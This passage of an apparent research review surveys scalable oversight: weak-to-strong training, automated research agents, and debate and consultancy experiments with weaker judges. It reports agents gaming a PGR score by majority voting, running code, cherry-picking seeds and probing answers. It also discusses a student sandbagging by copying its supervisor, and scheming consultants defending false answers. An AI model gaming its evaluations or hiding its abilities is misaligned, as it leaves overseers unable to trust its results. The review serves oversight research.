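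### Reasoning

Most of these tasks require a single short answer, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran a test that involved reasoning. Their supervisor, which solved only 4% of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, wrote solutions to a different set of competition problems. Two stronger students learned from these solutions by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that match a label. The students recovered 73% and 84% of the improvement that correct labels would have brought, and over 90% with filtering, although only 69% of the remaining labels were correct.

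The absolute gains were modest. The larger student solved 18.9% of AIME problems before training, 26.6% after training on filtered labels, and 27.4% after training on correct ones. The filtered labels thus produced 91% of the gain from correct labels, so the weak supervisor was almost as useful as an answer key for this amount of training. This result does not show how far the student could improve with more training.

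Several methods from 2026 avoid copying the supervisor's answers. *Allspark* (2026) describes one that compares a weak model before and after reinforcement learning, then rewards the strong student for changing in the same direction. Habits the weak model had both before and after training cancel out in this comparison, so the student is rewarded less for picking up the weak model's general limitations.

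Supervision can also be weak when no weaker model is involved. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models on very few problems, on rewards that were sometimes wrong, and on substitute rewards that could be computed without knowing the correct answers. Some models kept improving on new problems for a long time, while others quickly reached the maximum reward by memorising. The best predictor of which models kept improving was whether their reasoning steps supported their answers before this training. Llama 3.2 3B failed in all three settings at first, but succeeded in all of them after further pretraining on relevant text and training on worked solutions.

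### Labels for unfamiliar examples

In the original experiment, the supervisor labels the same kind of examples it trained on. But a human overseeing superhuman AI would often judge work unlike anything they had seen before. Jeon and colleagues compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine.

The researchers tested it with image classifiers. The supervisor was AlexNet, from 2012, and the student was DINO, a much newer model. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the supervisor scored 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the ceiling 74.5%, which gives a PGR of 61%. The researchers then corrupted the images in 19 ways. On 11 of these corruptions, the student did worse than its supervisor.

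On three other image collections, the supervisor had to label wildlife photographs from new locations, tissue samples from new hospitals and satellite images from different years. The average PGR was about 2%. The students averaged 46.8% and the ceilings 81.2%, so the large model could do these tasks well but hardly learned to do so from the supervisor's labels.

Text tasks suffered less when the supervisor faced unfamiliar data. PGR ranged from 11% to 50% on product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, and was about 18% on American medical exam questions labelled by a supervisor trained on Indian ones. When a supervisor trained to judge helpfulness judged harmlessness instead, PGR was 22%, almost the same as the 23% for a supervisor trained on harmlessness. However, the students taught by the helpfulness-trained supervisor had three times as many examples to learn from, so this comparison understates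 the damage from the change of subject.

Using several supervisors helped because some performed much better on the new images than others. Jeon and colleagues had the student adjust the weight of each supervisor's labels during training. With three supervisors, the average PGR on the new image collections rose to 16%. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, even though it saw no correct labels. The supervisors differed only in their random starting points, so their mistakes may have been easier to tell apart than those of human experts who share the same training.

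### Automated researchers

By 2026, AI systems could search for better training methods themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. It was similar to the reward modelling task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered little of the performance gap between weak and strong models.

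Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 23%. The nine agents could propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings and code. They reached 97% after five more days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point helped, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

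Many of the successful methods used the student to decide which labels to trust. One, which scored 93%, searched the student's internal activations for a pattern that behaved like a distinction between true and false, then gave more weight to examples where this pattern agreed with the supervisor's label. Another, which scored 78%, estimated how likely the supervisor was to be wrong about each example and combined that estimate with the student's answer from before training to produce new labels. It trained the student on these labels, then used the improved student to revise them.

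The methods transferred only partly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one reached a PGR of 94% on checking answers to mathematics problems, but only 47% on checking code, which was still twice the PGR of the human-tuned methods. The second-best method reached 75% on mathematics and made results worse on code. It depended heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code.

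Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The method was the one that had scored 78% on the small models, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective. Sonnet 4's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for these preferences too crudely, by having the model choose A or B without reasoning first. There is no evidence yet that the approach works at scale, though one failed attempt with one method isn't strong evidence that it can't.

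The agents also gamed the score. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, which made the supervisor unnecessary. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Some worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR went up. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic says it found and disqualified the entries that used them, but the agents could still tune their methods to the test data because they had unlimited submissions.

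The 97% therefore shows how well a weak supervisor's labels can work when researchers have already used an answer key to find a suitable training method. People overseeing a superhuman system would have to choose the method without an answer key. They could develop it on tasks with known answers and hope that it transfers, so the results on code and Sonnet 4 matter at least as much as the 97%.

### What the student knows beforehand

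If weak labels mainly draw out what the student already knows, they shouldn't work on a student that knows very little. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using 154 copies of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. They trained each copy on labels from a model with about 1 billion parameters that judged which chatbot answers were more helpful or less harmful.

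The earliest copies, including the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. Later copies improved gradually until the results levelled off and fluctuated. Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition, although that term suggests a sudden jump.

A copy learned better from weak labels when it already represented the distinction in question clearly. Yao and colleagues measured how clearly each copy represented the distinction by fitting a linear classifier to its internal activations. In one set of Pythia results, the classifier's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' scores.

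A weaker model can even help during pretraining, provided that the student also learns from real text. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter student partly on ordinary text and partly on the predictions of other models. A teacher less than half the student's size, trained on less text, improved the student's average benchmark accuracy by 1.3% compared with pretraining on text alone. Teachers trained on the least text made the student worse if they were no larger than it was. The real text limited the damage a bad teacher could do, but there would be no equivalent data to correct bad labels for superhuman work.

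This dependence on prior knowledge underlies one of Burns and colleagues' two main reservations about their results, which they call pretraining leakage. Their students were pretrained on vast amounts of human writing, which probably included questions and answers much like those in the benchmarks. The largest models could do many of the tasks nearly as well with five examples as with full training. Superhuman knowledge won't be written down in this way, so it may be harder to draw out. The image experiments offer some reassurance, because DINO was pretrained without labels and still learned to outperform AlexNet on ordinary photographs.

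Their other reservation, imitation saliency, is about how easily the student can learn to copy its supervisor. Language models get a great deal of practice at predicting what people will say, but little at predicting the mistakes of smaller language models. In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but a superhuman student might find it easy to work out what its human supervisor would answer and give that answer instead of the correct one. Larger models may be better at this, in which case the favourable trend on the language benchmarks could reverse when the supervisor is human.

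These experiments didn't include a student that deliberately underperformed, which would be harder still to train. If it hid its ability by answering exactly as its supervisor would, it would fit the labels perfectly and training would have nothing to correct. Researchers could see that its PGR was zero if they had an answer key. Otherwise, its answers would look just like those of a student that knew no more than its supervisor.

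## Debate experiments in which the judge lacks information

In a debate, the overseer hears stronger systems argue before it decides, whereas in weak-to-strong training it labels examples without the stronger model's help. Testing whether debate helps requires debaters who know more than the judge, so the best-known early experiments let only the debaters read a story.

### Why researchers hid a story

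The questions come from QuALITY, the reading benchmark that Bowman and colleagues also used. Most of the stories are science fiction of about 5,000 words. Because the stories are fictional, general knowledge hardly helps. The judge chooses between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The later experiments kept only hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but answered correctly with unlimited time.

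Debaters can quote the story, and software checks that each quotation matches the text. These quotations are the judge's only direct evidence of what the story says.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, explain why they chose to hide the story from the judge. They had also tried using a less capable judge, with GPT-4 debating in front of Anthropic's Claude 2. On tasks such as the MMLU exam questions, Claude 2 did no better with the debates than without them, and the researchers suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments. Models also tended to concede when they had to defend a wrong answer to an exam question, whereas a long story contains passages that either side can quote. Hiding the story made the judge depend on the debaters, even when the judge was the strongest model available.

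Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, made a similar choice. He expected differences in ability to matter more eventually, but thought hidden information was more likely to work with the models of the time.

### Two null results

In the earliest of these experiments, the judges could see the story but had too little time to read it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue briefly for each answer and choose up to three supporting excerpts. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds to answer each question. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate when they also had the excerpts but not the arguments.

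The writers had worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in misleading arguments. Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and gave judges five minutes. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and excerpts, 72.8% after reading the arguments and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments too. These differences weren't statistically significant.

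This was a demanding test of debate because even judges who heard no arguments could search the story and had excerpts chosen by someone familiar with it. In later experiments, judges who heard neither a debate nor a consultant had only the question and the two answers.

### Human debaters and consultants

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story at all, and the exchange continued until the judge was ready to decide. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 of quotation, and each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

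The researchers also introduced consultancy as a baseline. They meant it as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a model may learn to sound truthful because its raters can't tell whether it is telling the truth.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, compared with an estimated maximum of 92.5%. They did better in debates even though they saw less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The most common problem in debates that went wrong was that the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expected that more skilled experts would make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable.

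They also ran the experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges were right more often when it did so (87%) than when it argued for the right answer (74%). The researchers took the comparison between GPT-4 and people as support for their prediction, but the evidence is thin because it covers only two levels of skill and the GPT-4 results didn't differ significantly from the human ones. The researchers had also been collecting debates for about four months before they developed the consultancy baseline.

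Radhakrishnan tested the prediction about debate with versions of Claude 2 that wrote only opening statements. A trained judge reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 67% for one that saw no arguments. However, more persuasive debaters didn't clearly make judges more accurate.

### Debates between language models

Khan and colleagues got a clearer result with stronger models and three rounds of argument. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and consultants. The judges were 21 paid people and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo that couldn't see the story. Consultants could write twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge read about the same amount in debate and consultancy.

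| Judge accuracy | Debate | Consultancy | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human experts, human judges | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 experts, human judges | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo experts, human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo experts, model judge | 76% | 54% | 48% |

When the model judge could read the story, it scored 92.5%. Debate therefore closed about 62% of the gap between judging unaided and judging with the text, while consultancy closed about 13%. Human judges did better with debate whether they read a finished transcript or asked questions between rounds, and asking questions didn't make them more accurate. Combining several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy with debate to 95–98%.

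The human results for debate and consultancy come from only 47 questions, and those for unaided judges come from a separate set of 24. Debate's 28-point gain over unaided judging is therefore less certain than its 10-point gain over consultancy, which compares verdicts on the same questions.

### Making debaters more persuasive without an answer key

Khan and colleagues improved their debaters without an answer key, mainly through best-of-N sampling. A debater writes N versions of its argument, and another model that hasn't read the story estimates how likely each version is to persuade a judge. The debater uses the version with the highest estimate. Some debaters also revised their arguments using suggestions from a critic that had read the story. The researchers applied these methods in different amounts to four language models, creating 20 debaters of varying skill.

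The debaters met in a Swiss tournament, which pairs players with similar records so that they don't all have to play each other. Each pair debated 291 questions twice, swapping sides. The researchers calculated the Elo ratings that best fitted the results when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. A high rating means that a debater often persuades the judge, whichever answer it defends.

The researchers had a good reason not to select debaters by how accurate they made the judge. A debater can make the judge perfectly accurate by conceding whenever it has to defend a wrong answer, but this strategy is useless on questions where the debater doesn't know which answer is wrong.

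Each debater argued against a copy of itself on a different set of 400 questions to measure the judge's accuracy. The judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters, but less accurate with consultants who persuaded it more often.

In debate, accuracy also rose with the debaters' ratings when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were the judges, though both were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo. The trend was weaker when a model other than the judge chose the arguments. Human judges were also less accurate when the debaters were weaker, but their accuracy didn't follow the ratings closely. It was almost the same for two debaters rated 139 points apart, and higher when GPT-4-Turbo was the debater, though its rating was only 62 points above the better of those two.

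Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found a similar relationship by evolving the instructions given to debaters. In one test, Elo ratings and judge accuracy correlated at 0.89. This test used a small model and only ten questions. It also included strategies the researchers had deliberately kept inept, which makes a high correlation easier to get. In a run with 100 questions, deceptive strategies overtook those based on rational argument in the last two of 20 generations.

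### Measuring the advantage of truth

Khan and colleagues also gave each debater two separate ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect answers. If debater 1 defends the correct answer against debater 2, then

$$P(\text{judge picks the correct answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E^{I}_{2} - E^{C}_{1})/400}}$$

where E^C is a debater's rating with the correct answer and E^I its rating with the incorrect one. The difference between a debater's own two ratings, E^C − E^I, is the advantage it gets from defending the truth. Calculating this requires an answer key, unlike the overall rating.

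If arguing for the correct answer gave no advantage, a debate between two copies of the same model would lead the judge to that answer half the time. An advantage of 100 rating points would raise this to 64%, and 200 points to 76%. In the tournament, debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Since the formula converts the advantage directly into judge accuracy, this is largely the same finding as the rising slope. But the accuracy tests on new questions show that the pattern wasn't limited to the tournament's questions.

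The advantage may partly reflect the debaters' reluctance to lie. All of them were chatbots with some training in honesty, and they sometimes conceded when arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues don't know whether debate would work as well with deceptive models.

### How much the quotations do

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judge was more accurate when debaters could only quote the story than when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could argue but not quote. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, similar to what Parrish and colleagues had found with human writers. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations.

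Without checks on quotations, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct. The judge also has to take the checks into account. With the researchers' first instructions, the model judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones.

Debates on other subjects would need a similar source of trusted evidence. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics, but some of a stronger model's knowledge may be hard to cite or check with any tool.

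### How the baselines flatter debate

An unaided judge is a weak baseline because, as *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out, a judge who hears a debate about a hidden text also gets more information than one who doesn't. The rise from 60% to 88% therefore includes whatever people would have gained from seeing a few well-chosen passages without any debate.

Like debate, consultancy gives the judge evidence, but from only one side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) separated the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of rebuttal by showing judges two independent consultancies, one for each answer. On easier questions, judges scored 73.5% with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate, so rebuttal added only 0.3 percentage points. On harder questions, they scored 56.7%, 62.0%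 and 65.7%, so hearing both sides accounted for more than half of debate's advantage over a single consultant.

The downward slope for consultancy also results partly from how accuracy is calculated. Consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the judge's accuracy is the average of how often it accepts correct consultants and how often it rejects incorrect ones. If a consultant persuades the judge 90% of the time when right and 50% when wrong, the judge's accuracy is 70%. If those figures rise to 98% and 80%, accuracy falls to 59%. If a consultant always persuades the judge, accuracy is 50%, and Khan and colleagues included this theoretical endpoint when they fitted their line. Debate has no such endpoint because one debater always loses.

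Michael and colleagues assigned answers at random so that debate and consultancy would start from even odds, but they acknowledge that a model trained on human feedback may be right more than half the time. In *Open consultancy*, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposes training the consultant to be convincing and letting it choose which answer to defend. If the truth is easier to defend, even a scheming model would usually do best by choosing it. Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY. One reply argues that judges who hear only one side may find a false argument just as convincing as a true one, in which case a scheming model could choose the wrong answer every time. Kenton and colleagues later tested versions of debate and consultancy in which the AI chooses its answer.

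### A gap in access, not ability

All 20 debaters in the tournament could read the whole story, so the information gap stayed the same while their skill varied. The rising slope shows that judges benefit when debaters get better at using the same information, but it doesn't show what happens as the information gap widens.

When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, none of the debaters was based on a stronger model. Some were when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, and accuracy still rose with the debaters' ratings. However, these judges only had to weigh short arguments and quotations from a story. A debater can help a judge who hasn't seen the text by quoting the right paragraph, but that won't help a judge who can't follow the reasoning.

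Carro and colleagues wanted a broader gap between debaters and judges, so they didn't give the debaters any text that the judges couldn't see. The judges were people without expertise in the subject and models that scored lower than the debaters on standard benchmarks.

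## Debate experiments in which the judge is less able

If the judge can see everything the debaters can, the debaters can help only with knowledge or reasoning, which the judge has to assess with its own weaker ability. In a debate about a mathematics problem, both sides can present a derivation that looks sound, and no software marks false steps as it marked false quotations in the story experiments.

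The judge's unaided score is also harder to beat in these experiments. A judge who hasn't read the story is close to guessing, so almost any evidence helps. But a weak model that can see a mathematics problem will often solve it unaided, and the debaters may then persuade it to abandon the right answer.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of this kind in 2024, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, as in the earlier experiments. In another five, the judge had the same information as the debaters. These five covered exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic, graduate-level science and common misconceptions. The ninth task consisted of questions about images. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, and the judge was either the same model or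 one of three weaker ones.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks. Consultancy is a weak baseline, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The comparison with judges who answered alone was much less favourable to debate.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
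|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as debaters) | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had nothing to learn from copies of itself. The two judges of intermediate ability are therefore the best test of oversight, and they gained little or nothing from debate. GPT-3.5's gain is weak evidence because it is one of several comparisons and only just reached significance. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference.

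One round of debate worked as well as three, and choosing the most persuasive of four drafts didn't make judges more accurate. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no clear difference or made them less accurate. The researchers suspect that weak judges who did their own reasoning paid less attention to the debaters' better reasoning. They also note that language models get far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, so training them as judges might help.

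Stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate when an article was hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less. Every debater was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer, but unlike in the tournament run by Khan and colleagues, this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debater's overall rating. The encouraging trend in that tournament may therefore depend partly on judges needing the debaters to tell them what a text says.

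### Letting the AI choose its answer

People normally ask an AI system what it thinks the answer is, so a consultant that has to defend a randomly assigned answer is unusual. In open consultancy, the AI instead chooses which answer to defend.

In the version of consultancy that Roger describes in *Open consultancy*, the consultant picks which answer to argue for. The judge is needed only during training, and afterwards users accept the consultant's answer. Letting the consultant choose can encourage honest work that debate discourages. If a mathematical question takes a long calculation to settle, a debater with an assigned answer risks undermining its own case by doing the calculation, whereas an open consultant can do it first and then choose. Roger gave even odds that this version would beat debate on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

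Kenton and colleagues ran a simpler test that didn't require training a consultant. They used only the consultancies in which the assigned answer happened to match the one the model gave when asked directly. The judge still made the final decision. The consultant's preferred answer was right for 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of image questions. Judges tended to accept the consultant's answer, so they scored well when it was right and badly when it was wrong.

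The researchers compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other must argue against it. Judges caught many more of the wrong answers in open debate, but they also rejected more of the right ones. On questions about an article hidden from the judge, overall accuracy was higher with open consultancy. When nothing was hidden, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, and weaker judges were less accurate with open debate.

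Overall accuracy can hide how many errors the judge catches. Suppose an AI system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. After open consultancy, a judge accepts 76 of the right answers and rejects 4 of the wrong ones. After open debate, the judge accepts 70 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones. The judge is 80% accurate in both cases, but so is someone who accepts every answer without reading it and catches no errors. If the verdicts are used to train the system, accepting wrong answers teaches it to repeat them, so debate would be the better choice here despite the equal accuracy.

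In an exchange with Kenton and colleagues, Roger said he wasn't surprised that open consultancy fails when the consultant is mistaken, because he sees it as a way to find out what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes. He most wanted to know whether a consultant trained to be convincing would start defending answers it believes are false because they are easier to defend. The 2024 experiment can't test this, because the consultant wasn't trained on the judge's verdicts.

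### When a critic helps

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, which is a fairer baseline. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution and defends it. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the solution and either agrees or disagrees, so neither copy has to defend a position it would not have chosen. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct.

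The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

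| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +0.157 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +0.140 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +0.014 (not significant) |
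| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.002 (not significant) |

With simpler instructions for the judge, the larger Qwen pairing gained only 7.3 points from debate, so debate helped three of the five pairings by about 7 to 16 points. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which three pairings benefited. On code, debate helped the larger Qwen pairing, which had a gap of 8.5 points, but not the smaller one, which had a gap of 13.2 points.

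A better predictor of success was whether the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones more reliably than the judge could from the solution alone. The critic was clearly better at this in the three successful pairings, but not meaningfully better in the other two. Every model in the experiment was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the models for which debate failed, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to succeed.

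The judge also had to examine the critic's claims. In the successful pairings, judges who reached correct verdicts after a debate had nearly always worked through the problem themselves. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the share fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges tended to treat the critic's opinion as testimony and summarise it.

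Where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first message, and rebuttals changed few verdicts. On code, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant, which could only defend another solution, didn't produce a similar gain and made the smallest judge worse. By contrast, in the story experiments, where the second consultant could reveal new evidence, hearing a consultant for each side accounted for much of debate's advantage.

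### A better judge gains less

Elasky and colleagues then gave the transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing to a stronger judge, the same 122-billion-parameter model as the debaters. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 0.140 to 0.033 because scores after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while scores after debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837.

In this pairing, debate made the weaker judge about as reliable as the stronger one, which is what an overseer would want. Their similar scores may also point to a limit of debate, because judges in all three successful pairings scored within three points of their critic. If a judge's reliability mostly depends on the critic's ability to tell right from wrong, a better judge won't help much unless the critic improves too.

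The change in instructions shows that telling a weak judge to be careful can backfire if the judge can't check claims reliably. Under the original instructions, the judge had to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example before deciding. Without them, the smaller judge's consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.774. In a sample of debates where this judge had wrongly overruled both the proposer and the critic, it had often invented counterexamples, some with arithmetic mistakes.

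The evidence for these conditions comes from only five pairings, in which the two conditions always held or failed together. It is unclear whether a judge who defers to a better critic would gain as much as one who checks. Unlike a research plan, code and logic puzzles also give a judge something definite to work through, such as a test input or a grid.

### People with mistaken beliefs

Human judges often have an opinion before the debate starts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It was given reference sources to cite, so part of its advantage was access to information.

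Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's advantage came mainly from judges with mainstream views, who finished at 71% after debate and 56% after consultancy. Sceptics finished at 69% after debate and 64% after consultancy, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Consultants did harm mainly by talking people out of correct beliefs. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one, that person kept the right answer only 49% of the time. People with mainstream views went from a correct belief to a mistaken one in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates. The opposing debater seems to have helped people keep correct beliefs, which is useful even if they learn nothing new.

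Carro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 no reference text and chose subjects few people know well, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and gave up. They wrote the false statements to be plausible and to fit a common misconception, such as the belief that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They collected 507 human judgments across five experiments.

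In the main debate experiment, the accuracy of the 92 judges rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among 80 judges in the consultancy experiment, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Consultancy nevertheless raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than debate produced.

Debate moved more people to the right answer than away from it. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer switched away from it. If people had guessed again after reading, the switches to and from the right answer would have been much more evenly divided.

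Despite the gain, the final 53 correct verdicts out of 92 are too few to rule out guessing, which would score 50% with two possible answers. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, and the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues asked people about a related question that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly higher than the 50.6% on the original question before the debate.

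An overseer could still benefit from such judges by acting only on their confident verdicts. Across two of the experiments, judges were right 61% of the time. Those who reported a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

### Model judges with little to learn

Carro and colleagues found mixed results for model judges. Five commercial models, given no instructions about what to believe, answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before the debate. Only GPT-5.2 improved by a statistically significant amount after the debate, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which narrowly missed significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

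The commercial models probably already had most of the factual knowledge, so these results are weak evidence about judges who face a wide capability gap. Gemma's collapse is more worrying. Gemma had enough knowledge to do fairly well alone, but it wasn't good enough at weighing arguments to keep its correct answers.

The researchers also told model judges what to believe about each topic, giving half of them a true belief and half a false one. Debate significantly raised the average accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to about 60% for both. When Claude Sonnet 4 had been given the false belief, its accuracy fell slightly, from 13% to 8%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges to stay in character but also to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. A judge that didn't change its mind may just have been following the first instruction.

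Rahman and colleagues found no such weakness in a small model. After debates about COVID-19, Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o (69.8%) and the human judges. Its accuracy was 19 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Those debaters could cite sources, which may have made their arguments easier to assess.

### Panels and pressure to agree

Combining judges helped people more than it helped models. Carro and colleagues formed human juries after the experiments by grouping people who had read the same debate into threes and combining their individual verdicts. The juries' accuracy by simple majority vote rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In one of the experiments that supplied these verdicts, participants then discussed the debate in small groups, but their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%.

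Among model judges, discussion mostly produced conformity. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority judge changed its answer 54% of the time, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Without that requirement, minority judges changed their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of different models, they changed more often when they were wrong, and this pattern was clear with seven judges. The judges in the mixed panels were also assigned different personalities, so the mix of models may not explain the difference.

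### Letting the experts settle it

Another approach is to have the stronger models resolve their disagreement before the judge decides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used 620 expert-level questions that two models had independently answered differently, with one of them right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer, while in the collaborative version the models looked for the specific point on which they disagreed and could adopt each other's answer. The judges were two small models that answered about 20% of the questions correctly on their own.

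Judges averaged 62.1% accuracy after collaboration, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two models without any interaction, and 49.2% after debate. Picking one of the two proposed answers at random would score 50%, so debate did not help these judges choose between them.

For one pair of consultants, Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different ability. Collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate led by about 3 points with stronger ones. The researchers think stronger judges can extract useful information from the conflict between the debaters.

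The weak judges contributed almost nothing to the collaborative result. The two consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Following the stronger consultant in each pair would have given an average accuracy of 64.6%, slightly better than the procedure achieved. The experiment also assumes that the consultants are trying to find the truth. If they weren't, they could agree on a false answer, and a judge like this would accept it.

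### An advantage the judge can use

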